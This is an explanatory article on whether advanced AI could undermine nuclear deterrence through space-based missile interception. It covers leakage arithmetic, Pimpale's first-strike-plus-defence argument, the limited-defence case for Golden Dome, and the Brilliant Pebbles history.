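# Could advanced AI make nuclear weapons obsolete by detecting and intercepting missiles from space?

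## Nuclear deterrence, missile flight and what "obsolete" would mean

Nuclear deterrence is the practice of preventing an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation. It has restrained the major powers since the late 1950s, partly because nobody can reliably stop a nuclear missile in flight. The United States has tried to do so for more than 65 years, at a cost of about $400 billion. According to the American Physical Society's study *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), no system so far has proved effective against a realistic long-range attack. The latest attempt, the Golden Dome programme that President Trump ordered in January 2025, includes work on interceptors in orbit. Some writers on AI have begun to argue that advanced AI could succeed where earlier programmes failed. By advanced AI, they mean AI that does most expert research, engineering and planning work at least as well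 as people. It would design or run a large constellation of satellites that detect missiles as they rise and destroy them. If that worked well enough, nuclear arsenals would no longer deter anyone, but it is hard to say how well it would have to work.

### Deterrence and the second strike

The size of an arsenal matters less than how much of it would still work after an attack, as Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, explained in an interview with the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours. A state has a second-strike capability if it can retaliate with nuclear weapons after an opponent has struck first. While two rivals both have it, striking first is suicidal. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) describe this arrangement as a central reason the United States and the Soviet Union never went to total war.

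Lalwani sees three ways to take a second strike away from a rival. An attacker could destroy the whole arsenal in a disarming first strike, cut the communications through which leaders order retaliation, or build missile defences good enough to stop the retaliation. An attacker could also combine these methods. Pimpale (2026) points out in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that the stronger the defence, the less thorough the first strike has to be. The defence might have to stop only the weapons that the first strike missed, which could be a small part of the original arsenal.

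The largest nuclear powers spread their long-range warheads over three kinds of launcher so that some will survive an attack. Some warheads are on land-based missiles, either in hardened silos, which only a near-direct hit will destroy, or on large trucks that move around to hide. Russia and China have these mobile launchers. The United States does not because, as Lalwani's co-author Sam Winter-Levy told the same podcast, Americans would not accept nuclear missiles on their highways. Other warheads are on submarines, which most analysts regard as the hardest to find. The rest are assigned to bombers, which can take off on warning of an attack.

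Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, estimate the arsenals as they stood in January 2026:

| State | Usable warheads | For land-based missiles | For submarines | For bombers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 1,092 | 928 | 586 |
| United States | 3,700 | 800 | 1,895 | 805 |
| China | 620 | 509 | 72 | 20 |
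| North Korea | about 60 | all, as far as outsiders know | none operational | none listed |

Most of the remaining warheads in the Russian and American rows are short-range weapons. Many of the long-range warheads are also in storage. Russia has about 1,600 warheads mounted on ballistic missiles and the United States about 1,370, while China may have only 34 deployed with its forces. These figures have become less certain since February 2026, when the New START treaty expired, ending the declarations that Russia and the United States made about their deployed forces.

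### One missile's flight

A modern solid-fuel missile takes about 35 minutes to reach a city 10,000 km away, according to *Space-based Missile Defense* (Wright, 2026), a technical review from MIT.

The boost phase is the period when the rocket motors burn. For this missile it lasts about three minutes and ends with the missile some 200 km up; for other present-day long-range missiles it lasts up to five minutes. Interception is hard in this phase because an interceptor must reach the missile within two to four minutes of launch, so the defence has to fire less than a minute after its sensors confirm the launch. A hit will probably not destroy the warhead, but it stops the missile from reaching full speed, so the warhead falls short and may hit other people. Once the motors have burned out, the warhead has the speed it needs to reach its target.

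In the midcourse phase, which comes next, the warhead coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes. The defence has time to intercept it but struggles to tell it from decoys, because without air resistance a light balloon travels as fast as a heavy warhead. Such decoys are the main reason for the interest in boost-phase defence.

In the terminal phase, the warhead re-enters the atmosphere at an altitude of about 100 km and reaches its target in less than a minute. Interceptors have to be based close to the target, so each battery can protect only a small area, such as one city or military base.

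The United States already has a midcourse defence. *Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) System*, a reference page from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists 44 interceptors, 40 at Fort Greely in Alaska and four at Vandenberg in California. Each is a three-stage rocket carrying a kill vehicle, which steers into the warhead and destroys it by collision. The government built the system to stop a limited attack, and it has hit its target in 11 of 20 tests since 1999, all under scripted conditions. The American Physical Society expects crews to fire four or five interceptors at every object that might be a warhead, so 44 would cover roughly ten objects. A replacement interceptor is behind schedule. The Missile Defense Agency first aimed to field it in 2028 and now plans a flight test in 2029, while its builder, Lockheed Martin (2026), speaks of fielding it by 2030.

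### AI as operator and AI as engineer

Advanced AI could improve missile defence in two ways that are often conflated. It could operate the defence during the minutes of an attack, reading the sensors, judging whether a bright plume comes from a missile or a satellite launch, choosing which interceptors to fire and correcting their course. It could also do engineering work years earlier, designing interceptors and satellites, planning the factories and making all of it cheaper. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) predicts that a government with powerful AI would use it in both ways, to develop new generations of weapons and defences and to make decisions in real time.

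The two roles have different limits. Even an excellent operator can use only the interceptors that have been built and are within range, and an engineer's ten thousand cheap interceptors are useless if the order to fire comes two minutes late. Pimpale's argument is mostly about the engineer. A companion essay, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, compares today's 44 interceptors with a constellation of around 100,000 in space, which AI-driven cost cuts might bring within a superpower's normal defence budget.

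The operator role would be a large break with present practice. Kristensen and Korda note that AI already has a place in nuclear command systems, but that analysts assume it mainly does supporting work, such as predicting maintenance, running training simulators and routine monitoring, and stays away from launch decisions. A boost-phase defence would not launch nuclear weapons, but it would have to fire rockets over another nuclear power's territory almost automatically.

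### Three meanings of "obsolete"

The claim that missile defence would make nuclear weapons obsolete could mean that no warhead gets through. It could mean that so few get through that a leader would accept the loss. Or it could mean that the weapons no longer affect what rivals dare to do to each other. A defence might meet one of these standards and fall far short of another.

Leakage, the share of attacking warheads that gets through, is the measure for the strictest meaning of "obsolete". If each warhead has the same chance *p* of getting through, independently of the others, an attack with *n* warheads produces *n* × *p* hits on average, and the chance that none lands is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 100 warheads and 1 percent leakage, one warhead lands on average, and the chance that none does is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. To have a 90 percent chance of stopping all 100, the defence needs leakage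 of about 0.1 percent.

| Leakage | 100 warheads: average hits | 100 warheads: chance of none | 1,600 warheads: average hits | 1,600 warheads: chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | practically nil | 160 | practically nil |
| 1% | 1 | 37% | 16 | practically nil |
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 90% | 1.6 | 20% |
| 0.01% | 0.01 | 99% | 0.16 | 85% |

The 1,600 in the last two columns is roughly the number of warheads Russia has mounted on ballistic missiles. For comparison, when Iran fired about 120 ballistic missiles at Israel in April 2024, around half failed on their own, and the American Physical Society estimates that the defenders stopped 60 to 80 percent of the rest. Letting 20 to 40 percent of those through counted as a success because the warheads were conventional and mostly aimed at air bases.

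Firing more than once at each warhead reduces leakage quickly if the shots fail independently. If every shot hits 55 percent of the time, as existing interceptors have in tests, six shots per warhead give leakage just under 1 percent. Nine give less than one in a thousand, but require 900 interceptors within reach for 100 warheads. The American Physical Society stresses that the shots may not fail independently. If one misses because of a design flaw, or because the kill vehicle cannot tell the warhead from a balloon, the next eight will probably miss too.

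Shared failures also change what average leakage means. A defence that stops all 100 warheads 99 times in 100, and lets them all land the other time, has an average leakage of 1 percent. That is the same average as if each warhead independently had a 1 percent chance of getting through, but the chance of no hits is 99 percent instead of 37 percent. An AI operator that ran every engagement with the same software would probably push a defence toward this all-or-nothing pattern. It is not obvious whether that is better, because the usual outcome improves but the worst one is the destruction of the country.

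A defender would also have to know the leakage rate. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, it takes about 3,000 engagements without a failure to be 95 percent confident that leakage is below one in a thousand. The United States has run 20 intercept tests of its midcourse system in 25 years, at $200 million to $300 million each. AI working as an engineer might make tests much cheaper, or replace many of them with simulation. But a simulation has to assume what the enemy's warheads and decoys look like, and the American Physical Society reports that the models for the present system have tended to be optimistic.

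The looser standard, a loss that a leader would accept, has no formula. One warhead over a large American city could kill a million people. At 1 percent leakage, an attack with 100 warheads has about an 8 percent chance of landing three or more. Winter-Levy says that a single surviving submarine, which could carry as many as 200 warheads, is probably enough to deny an attacker any meaningful victory. If the defence let through 1 percent of those 200, two would land on average, and the chance of none landing would be about 13 percent. It is hard to imagine a dispute that would lead a leader to take that gamble in peacetime. A leader who believed that nuclear war was coming anyway might see it differently, and could then be tempted to strike first even with a leaky defence.

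The broadest standard, and arguably the most politically important, is whether an arsenal still influences rivals. Winter-Levy gives the example of the United States, whose economy is about 15 times larger than Russia's and whose conventional forces are far stronger. Washington is still limited in how hard it can press Moscow on anything Russian leaders consider vital, because those leaders can raise the risk of nuclear escalation. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, similarly distinguishes "subnuclear dominance", in which an AI-enabled state can subdue rivals in other ways while nuclear deterrence still holds, from a "strategic monopoly", which overturns the nuclear balance. One of the paper's routes to a monopoly is a missile defence that eliminates an adversary's ability to strike back.

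By this standard, an attacker needs near certainty that its defence will work, while the other side needs only enough doubt to make the attacker hesitate. Even a perfect defence against ballistic missiles would not stop bombers or their cruise missiles. But the answer may differ greatly between countries. A defence that let through 1 percent of warheads would have a 90 percent chance of stopping every missile in a salvo of ten single-warhead North Korean missiles. Against Russia's deployed missiles, the same defence would let through about 16 warheads. North Korea's arsenal could therefore lose much of its deterrent value while Russia's kept nearly all of it.

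The American Physical Society also points out that a defence against nuclear missiles protects decisively only once it is nearly perfect, but affects rivals' strategy immediately, because they plan for what it may become in 20 years. Rivals are already responding to the existing American system, which has 44 interceptors and has hit its target in 11 of 20 tests. Vladimir Putin has presented new Russian weapons meant to counter American missile defences, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered underwater drone. The Pentagon reports that China's military gives the same reason for its work on decoys, multiple warheads and glide vehicles.

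## The case that advanced AI could break nuclear deterrence

The most detailed argument that advanced AI could break nuclear deterrence combines an imperfect missile shield with an imperfect first strike. Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, set it out in two essays in 2026, and other writers have made versions of it with different assumptions about AI. Nearly all of them see AI's main role as engineering the systems involved. AI has a smaller role in operating them, mostly sorting satellite images and helping to tell warheads from decoys.

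The argument has five premises:

1. Advanced AI can do most of the design, software, systems-integration and administrative work that makes aerospace hardware expensive.
2. This makes some known technologies affordable in the numbers required: constellations of surveillance satellites, space-based interceptors and more accurate missiles.
3. The state with the best AI can field them within a few years.
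4. Its rival, with weaker AI, cannot protect or replace its nuclear forces as quickly.
5. The leader then needs only a first strike that destroys most of the rival's arsenal and a defence that stops the rest.

If all five hold, the rival has lost its second-strike capability. The leader could then attack it, or coerce it with the threat of attack.

### Cheap engineering

Pimpale starts from the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Between half and 70 percent of their spending goes on research and development, which is mostly engineers' pay, and on overheads such as finance, legal work and compliance. He expects AI to do much of that work. Components follow a similar pattern. A star tracker, the camera a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost more than $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand. Most of the price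 covers design and testing, which the maker has to recover from a small number of sales. The cost of military hardware should have more room to fall, because it involves more paperwork and needs staff with security clearances, who are scarce and expensive.

Pimpale's scenario doesn't require better robots or superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. He sets it between 2032 and 2038, when AI does almost all routine office work and most programming, but human engineers still run the experiments. He concedes that current models are poor at mechanical design, but attributes this to a shortage of training data that AI companies could pay to fix.

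Cheaper engineering matters for deterrence because it changes the cost-exchange ratio, which compares what one side spends to stop a weapon with what the other side spends on the weapon. In Pimpale's illustration, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the defence loses any arms race. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the rival, without the same AI, still paid $1 million per missile, the defence would win. But the illustration assumes one interceptor per missile, and a defence in orbit would need more because most of its interceptors are over the wrong part of the Earth at any given moment.

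Surveillance satellites would help a country carry out a first strike by finding its enemy's submarines and mobile launchers. Better guidance would also help, because more accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads. Pimpale thinks this might reduce civilian deaths from millions to tens of thousands, and so make an attack easier for leaders to contemplate.

### A defence built for what survives

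Pimpale regards missile defence as the part that makes the plan viable, because every other part will miss something. His version has three layers. Ground-based interceptors like those now in Alaska would cost $3 million each instead of about $70 million, and each would carry tens of kill vehicles. About 100,000 space-based interceptors would attack missiles in the boost phase. Lasers would then fire a short pulse at each object that reached space. The pulse would slightly shift the path of a light decoy but not of a heavy warhead, so the ground-based interceptors could aim at the warheads.

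Pimpale arrives at 100,000 interceptors by assuming that it takes 10,000 in orbit to stop a single missile, then multiplying by ten to cover a salvo of ten missiles launched from the same place. He assumes that each interceptor weighs one tonne and costs $100,000, plus $100 per kilogram for launch, which gives a total of about $20 billion. Both prices are guesses about the future. Launch on today's Falcon 9 rocket costs about $1,600 per kilogram, and an official estimate for the interceptors of the 1980s comes to roughly $1 million each in today's money. At those prices, the same constellation would cost between $250 billion and $300 billion.

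Even at the lower price, the defence must spend about $2 billion on another 10,000 interceptors for each missile added to a salvo. This very poor cost-exchange ratio helps explain why Pimpale does not think such a system could stop an intact Russian or American arsenal. He claims only that it could cope with a weakened second strike.

It is less clear how weak the second strike has to be. In one passage he describes the surviving force as a few dozen warheads, and in another as a few dozen missiles, each of which could carry several warheads. If each warhead independently has a 1 percent chance of getting through, a defence has about a 70 percent chance of stopping all of 36 warheads, but only about a 6 percent chance of stopping everything from 36 missiles with eight warheads each. A single submarine can carry 10 to 20 missiles, so missing one submarine could leave a force closer to the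 larger figure.

### Surprise attack or open pressure

Pimpale estimates that a state with a sufficient AI lead could develop a workable disarming first strike in two to five years. He allows three to five years for building the missile defence alone, so this most important part would still be unfinished after two years. The pace would depend less on design than on production lines, rocket launches and unwritten manufacturing know-how that AI may not be able to supply.

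The leading country could use its advantage in two ways. It could prepare in secret and strike in peacetime, before the rival scatters its submarines and mobile launchers. Pimpale thinks this is technically the easiest approach. Or it could build in the open and let the rival see that retaliation would fail, hoping it gives in without a fight. Open coercion might kill no one, and discovery by spies would not ruin it. But it would give the rival years to work on countermeasures, and Pimpale accepts that keeping the ability to retaliate is usually easier than taking it away.

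These two paths are hard to combine. A surprise attack works best against a rival that suspects nothing, but the interceptors that would let the attacker survive retaliation are impossible to disguise. A government that watched 100,000 of them go into orbit would presumably send its submarines to sea. Pimpale therefore concludes that missile defence suits the open path much better than the secret one. The argument then depends heavily on its fourth premise, that the leader can answer each countermeasure faster than the rival can devise the next.

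### Why the rival might not keep up

Some Chinese researchers already fear that American AI could help find and destroy China's missiles before Beijing could retaliate. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reports this in *Beijing Sounds the Alarm*, citing a New York Times review of more than a hundred Chinese studies.

Pimpale considers four things a lagging state could do. The obvious one is to build more weapons, as the Soviet Union did when it learned of American missile defence plans. This would work for a while, but he argues that past arms races ended because both sides faced similar costs and eventually wanted to stop. If AI makes one side's weapons much cheaper, that side has less reason to stop, and the race gets worse for its rival every year.

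The lagging state could also threaten damage by means other than missiles, for example with weapons that spread radioactive fallout from its own territory. Pimpale thinks such a threat might well deter the leader but would do the lagging state enormous political harm. The lagging state could instead negotiate. He expects the leader to bargain based on the position it expects to hold in a few years, so the terms would look shockingly harsh at the time and generous later. To make the leader keep its word, he suggests that it could place military technology in escrow, to be released to the rival if it cheated, and that both sides could use AI inspectors whose memories they erase after each visit.

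His last option is to slow the leader's AI by restricting chips, sabotaging it or, at the extreme, attacking data centres. He thinks this has to happen early, because destroying a data centre does little once the models exist and the weapons are in place.

One reason to take the fourth premise seriously has nothing to do with interceptors. In *AI and International Security*, OpenAI researchers Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that AI speeds up research on undersea sensing tenfold from 2030, giving the field a century of progress by 2040. A navy cannot redesign its submarines every time the science advances. The United States began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020 and expects to finish it in 2031, and *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* notes that the class should serve until late in this century.

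The example is hypothetical, though, and it compares the speed of research with the speed of construction, but the leader also has to build its new sensors. Some of the rival's countermeasures are quick to build. Pimpale himself estimates that in weeks or months a government could put up mesh-and-fabric tunnels along remote roads to hide mobile launchers from radar satellites. The leader would need a new kind of satellite to see through them.

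### How big a lead, and how much AI

Other versions of the argument reach similar conclusions from quite different assumptions.

The essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* assumes that AI improves itself until it far exceeds human ability, putting the leader years, decades or even centuries ahead of its rivals in technology. Even so, it doubts that a first strike alone would be certain enough to risk. It also finds three problems with relying on defence alone: covering the whole planet is expensive, construction takes years, and nuclear weapons can arrive by torpedo, by stealth bomber or in a smuggler's truck. Like Pimpale, it finds the combination of a first strike and a defence plausible. On this view, nuclear arsenals give a state more time, which is useful only if the state has its own AI.

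The conclusions therefore differ by country. China could probably keep its deterrent even if the United States developed advanced AI first, because China's own AI industry could strengthen its forces. Russia has a far larger arsenal but almost no AI industry, and would gradually decline until nuclear weapons were its only remaining source of influence. Small nuclear powers are the most vulnerable. Pimpale agrees about Russia, which appears in his scenario only as a target, but he is much less confident that China or the United States could withstand the other.

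Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn in *Superintelligence Strategy* that if only one state had superintelligence, it might find its rivals' submarines and mobile launchers as well as build a missile defence. They predict that rivals would sabotage the AI projects of any state making an aggressive bid for dominance, an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. This sabotage might prevent any state from gaining the lead that Pimpale's scenario requires.

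Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the argument that requires the smallest lead and the most dramatic advances in AI. In his 2024 essay series, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he suggests that a lead of "mere months could be decisive" if AI quickly goes from human level to far beyond it. Robot factories could then build thousands of interceptors for every opposing missile.

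| Source | What the AI can do | Lead required | Expected outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pimpale | Most engineering work, short of superintelligence | Large, with no fixed size | First strike and defence together could work |
| *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* | Superintelligence | Years or more, over a rival without comparable AI | Arsenals buy time, and China probably keeps its deterrent |
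| Hendrycks and colleagues | Superintelligence | Sole possession | Monopoly is possible, but rivals would sabotage it |
| Aschenbrenner | Rapid jump to far beyond human ability, with robot factories | Months | Decisive even against nuclear deterrents |

Much of the disagreement about the size of the lead is about whether AI improves smoothly or in jumps. Pruet and colleagues distinguish the two cases. If capabilities rise gradually with computing power, a state that is slightly behind has slightly worse AI and little reason to panic. If they jump, that state could miss the jump that matters, which gives it a much stronger reason to attack first.

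How large an advantage a government needs before it acts also depends on what its leader is willing to lose. According to a comment below *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a government that cares about its cities needs an overwhelming advantage, while one that is ready to sacrifice them could act with a much smaller advantage.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes a weaker version of the argument in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026. He is not sure the nuclear deterrent would hold against what he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". His examples, which do not include missile defence, are submarine detection, influence operations against the people who run nuclear weapons and cyberattacks on warning satellites. He accepts that all of these may be infeasible, but argues that the stakes are too high to rely on that.

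### What the case depends on

Pimpale's version makes the most modest assumptions about AI, but it depends on the American lead lasting. He puts that lead over China at about seven months. A rival seven months behind would match the leader's design ability when a three-to-five-year construction programme had barely started. So the gap has to widen to several years, or the leader has to have factories and launch capacity that the rival cannot match. Pimpale thinks the first could happen, because better AI speeds up work on the next AI. The second is harder for the United States, since he also thinks China has the stronger industrial base. Stolen or leaked AI secrets would shrink any lead, and he says such secrets spread quickly between companies today.

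The case also depends on meeting three military conditions at once. The rival must fail to launch its missiles before they are destroyed, the attacker must find most of the rival's submarines and mobile launchers, and the defence must intercept whatever the rival still launches. If the three conditions were independent and each had a 90 percent chance of being met, the attack would succeed 73 percent of the time. To reach 95 percent overall, each would need a chance above 98 percent. A strong defence would let the attacker miss more submarines and launchers, but nobody could test that defence against a real second strike. An attacker targeting the United States might also have to disarm Britain and France at the same time, since both have nuclear weapons and a treaty commitment to defend it.

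## The case for a limited space-based missile defence

US developers and advocates of missile defence mostly claim much less than Pimpale. They want to stop a few missiles from a small state, protect the national leadership from a surprise attack, and leave a large nuclear power unsure whether a limited strike would work. They expect nuclear retaliation to keep deterring anything bigger. In their case for missile defence, AI's main role is to operate the system.

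The US government has moved towards this narrower aim. In his order of January 2025, published in the Federal Register as *The Iron Dome for America* (2025), President Trump complained that since 2002 American policy had only been to stay ahead of rogue states and of accidental or unauthorised launches. He called for a defence against "peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries". In September 2026 General Michael Guetlein, the Space Force officer in charge of Golden Dome, said the programme was prioritising "a coercive decapitation or rogue nation attack against the homeland". A decapitation attack is a surprise strike on the people who would order retaliation. Until then, no Pentagon official had publicly explained how the department could realistically carry out the order, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026).

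Officials have not given up the wider goal. In April, Marc Berkowitz, the assistant secretary of defense for space policy, told senators that Golden Dome would defend the whole country against every kind of air and missile threat. The limited aim therefore seems to be the priority for a first stage, due in 2028, with a more ambitious stage to follow by 2035.

### Why a leaky defence might still be useful

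Peters (2026), in *Missile Defense for the 21st Century*, makes the fullest case for a partial defence. Peters writes for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, and worries about "cheap shot" attacks, in which China or Russia, losing a conventional war, might fire a few conventional or low-yield nuclear missiles at targets in the United States. The attack would be big enough to frighten American leaders into a settlement but too small to provoke massive retaliation. The threat of retaliation is weakest against such attacks, since a president might not want to start a full nuclear war over a dozen missiles.

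Peters proposes a defence that can destroy at least 100 missiles. An attacker would then have to fire more than 100 to be confident of success, and an attack that size would almost certainly bring the massive retaliation the attacker was trying to avoid. Strategists call this deterrence by denial, which means persuading an opponent that an attack would fail rather than threatening retaliation.

A calculation shows how much a defence could do even if it lets some missiles through. Suppose an attacker wants to destroy six targets, and any missile that gets through destroys its target. Suppose also that the defence has the same chance of stopping each missile, regardless of what happens to the others.

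| Share of missiles the defence stops | Missiles needed for a 90% chance of destroying all six targets | Chance that at least one of six missiles gets through |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 100% |
| 50% | 36 | 98% |
| 80% | 114 | 74% |
| 95% | 474 | 26% |

A defence that stopped four missiles in five could not protect the United States from Russia's whole arsenal, but it would push this attack past Peters's threshold. As the last column shows, however, an attacker who only wanted to shock the American public, and might be satisfied with a single hit, would still have a 74 percent chance of getting one. Peters would reply that a failed attack also invites reprisals, so even a 26 percent chance of achieving nothing should make a leader hesitate. But the leader in this scenario is already losing a war, and may be desperate enough to take that risk.

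The table also assumes that the defence never runs out of interceptors, but Peters's numbers seem too low for that. He wants 64 new ground-based interceptors and between 1,500 and 2,200 in space. In *How Golden Dome's space-based missile interceptors would work* (Scoles, 2026), Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute calculates that about 1,900 in orbit would put an average of two within reach of any one launch point. The American Physical Society expects each object to need four or five shots, so the 64 on the ground would cover about 15 warheads, unless each interceptor carried several kill vehicles. This is well short of what 100 missiles would require, though it might be enough for a dozen.

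Peters wants interceptors in orbit partly because they would add another chance to shoot down a missile. If the space layer stopped 55 percent of missiles and the ground layer stopped 55 percent of the rest, together they would stop about 80 percent. Interceptors in orbit would also cover launches from any direction, while those in Alaska and California face mainly north and west. But Peters rates the current state of the space layer "marginal", and every other part of American missile defence "strong".

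The argument about decapitation is different because the defence would protect the ability to retaliate. In a decapitation strike, an attacker hopes that a few missiles, arriving with little warning, will kill the president and break the chain of command. If the defence might stop a few missiles, the attacker has to send more, and a larger attack is easier to recognise in time. Trump's order lists a secure American second strike among its aims. But defending against decapitation may not require weapons in space, because leaders work in a small number of known places, many of them around Washington, and terminal interceptors based nearby can protect a small area.

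The argument for a limited defence is simplest against North Korea, because even a slightly leaky defence would probably stop a small salvo. Quinlivan, Donohue and Harshberger (1990) suggested in *Strategic Defense Issues for the 1990s* that limited defences might protect the United States from smaller nuclear powers. Peters doubts that the existing 44 interceptors are still enough.

Advocates of a limited defence have to decide how large an attack it should stop. *Strategic Defenses*, a chapter written in the early Clinton years, pointed out that analysts usually pictured an accidental attack as one missile, although nobody could say why an accident would stop at one. A defence that must also stop a submarine commander who launches without orders faces 10 to 20 missiles, possibly with several warheads each. For boost-phase interceptors, the number of missiles fired together matters more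 than the size of the country that fires them.

### From BAMBI to Brilliant Pebbles

The United States has been studying this kind of defence since about 1960. The Pentagon's research agency examined orbiting interceptors under Project Defender, which led to a 1961 study called Ballistic Missile Boost Intercept (BAMBI). A 1960 Defender paper, quoted by Baucom (2004) in *The Rise and Fall of Brilliant Pebbles*, already contains much of today's debate. It argued that a missile is most vulnerable, and hardest to disguise, while its motors burn. It also warned that the defence would need "many thousands of interceptors in space", with only a small fraction in position at any moment. Its affordability would depend on the reliability of the equipment and on the enemy's countermeasures.

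President Reagan revived the idea in March 1983, when he announced the research programme that became the Strategic Defense Initiative. He hoped to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". Laser weapons proved too immature, so by 1987 the programme had settled on large satellites, known as "garages", that each held about ten small interceptors. Both critics and officials saw problems with the system's cost and vulnerability. The estimated cost of its first phase rose from $40–60 billion to $75–100 billion by April 1988, and one Soviet anti-satellite weapon could destroy a garage and everything inside it.

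Lowell Wood, a physicist at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, proposed scattering the interceptors instead. Each of his "Brilliant Pebbles" would orbit alone, with its own sensors and computer, and would choose and attack its target without instructions from the ground. Wood thought an interceptor of 1.5 to 2.5 kg was already possible, and that mass production would bring the price down to $100,000 each. He expected to need about 7,000, or in the worst case 100,000, which would cost $10 billion.

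Pimpale uses the same number and price for the 2030s. He relies on AI to make the interceptors that cheap, while Wood expected to do it with parts from camcorders and office computers. By 1989, cost estimates for a Brilliant Pebble already ranged from $250,000 to $1 million.

Wood's design had to pass a test that the Reagan administration had adopted from its arms control adviser Paul Nitze. A defence had to survive attack and be cost-effective at the margin, meaning that adding to the defence had to cost less than overcoming the addition. Gregory Canavan and Edward Teller, physicists at the Los Alamos and Livermore nuclear weapons laboratories, claimed in 1990 that orbiting interceptors of this kind would meet the cost requirement. Their claim is made more plausible by the fact that one interceptor could eliminate as many as ten warheads by hitting a Soviet missile in its boost phase. This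 advantage shrinks against missiles that carry a single warhead, including the North Korean ones that a limited defence is most likely to face.

JASON, an independent group of scientists who advise the government, reviewed the design in 1989 and found no technical "showstopper", but warned that commercial electronics might fail in the radiation from nuclear explosions and that countermeasures were a serious threat. It also favoured letting the interceptors act on their own. Interceptors that chose targets separately would waste some shots, but JASON thought the extra interceptors would probably cost less than a central battle manager, which an enemy could attack. A defence without a central battle manager was therefore an accepted design more than 35 years ago, which is directly relevant to AI's role as operator.

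In 1990, Heritage Foundation analysts urged Congress to protect the testing programme, which they expected to cost $250 million, because they thought it would soon lead to cheap and effective defences. Congress was unconvinced. Interceptors in orbit would also have broken the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and with the Cold War over, President George H. W. Bush narrowed the aim to defending against limited strikes. The Clinton administration then lost interest and the programme ended, so nobody found out whether Brilliant Pebbles would have met Nitze's test.

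### What supporters think has changed

The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and North Korea now has missiles that can reach American cities. Supporters also point to cheaper launches, mass-produced satellites, better sensors and AI.

Production was the weak point in 1989. Charles Infosino, who oversaw Brilliant Pebbles for the Pentagon, said in the Los Angeles Times article *‘Brilliant Pebbles’ a Last Hope?* that "the issue is mass production". SpaceX has since built thousands of communications satellites. Peters, who wants a defence that can survive several waves of attack, adds that commercial rockets could quickly replace interceptors used up in a war. Companies also sell other parts that might go into an interceptor. Scoles describes one, Voyager Technologies, that has bought makers of radiation-hardened electronics, precise satellite thrusters and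 solid-fuel rockets.

Peters compares the role of AI to that of a ride-hailing app. Networked satellites could work out which interceptor is best placed to hit a missile, much as the app works out which car is closest to a passenger. In announcing the interceptor contracts, the Space Force argued that the military must integrate its defences with AI to cope with the speed and manoeuvrability of new missiles, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force Reveals $3.2B in Space-Based Interceptor Awards for Golden Dome*. This use of AI as operator may be the least important of the four changes. Wood's designers already expected a small onboard computer to match interceptors to targets, and software cannot help when no interceptor is close enough.

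Wright used an actual proposal, Booz Allen Hamilton's Brilliant Swarms, to test the claim that new technology has changed the prospects for space-based missile defence. The company proposed 1,000 to 2,000 satellites of 40 to 80 kg each, made with off-the-shelf parts, for $25 billion. Wright estimates that a suitable kill vehicle would weigh about 30 kg before any propellant. Sensors account for only 6.6 kg. The steering thrusters and their controls take about 14.5 kg, because the vehicle has to swerve at 15 times the acceleration of gravity in its last ten seconds to hit a rocket that is still accelerating. The booster that pushes the vehicle out of orbit adds much more weight. Wright concludes that no system with satellites as light as those proposed could do what the company promised.

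So the improvements that shrank phones and cameras affect only a minor part of an interceptor's weight. Cheap launch probably helps more, since it makes heavy interceptors more affordable. As an engineering tool, AI would help most by finding lighter thrusters or cheaper ways to make them. North Korea's missiles have improved as well. Booz Allen assumed that a North Korean missile might give the defence seven or eight minutes before it released its warhead, but the newer solid-fuel Hwasong-18 appears to burn out in less than three.

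### Golden Dome at the end of 2026

In late 2025 and early 2026 the Space Force signed 20 agreements with 12 companies to develop prototype interceptors, worth up to $3.2 billion in total. The companies include established contractors such as Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman and newer firms such as Anduril, SpaceX and True Anomaly. The competition covers three types of weapon: one to hit missiles inside the atmosphere soon after launch, one to hit them just after they leave it, and one to hit them in the midcourse phase.

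The companies pay for much of the work themselves and compete for prizes. Breaking Defense's *Space-based interceptor contractors passed first Golden Dome milestone* (2026) reports Guetlein's description of the four stages, or "gates". The first covers design and tests of components. To pass the second, a company has to build something that can go into space. The third requires it to show that its system works there, and the fourth that it works with the rest of Golden Dome. Each team that passes the second gate will receive $126 million, and the first to do so will get $40 million more.

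| Date | Planned step |
|---|---|
| 2027 | Flight tests of prototype interceptors begin |
| 2028 | Space Force demonstrates an "initial capability" in orbit; Golden Dome's first stage is ready, built mainly by linking existing systems |
| June 2029 | First test against a missile in flight |
| 2030 | Earliest purchases of operational interceptors, according to ExecutiveGov |
| 2035 | Golden Dome's second stage is complete |

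On this schedule, the stage meant to protect against decapitation and rogue states comes a year before the first attempt to hit a missile with a space-based interceptor. The limited defence would therefore rely at first on ground-based and sea-based weapons.

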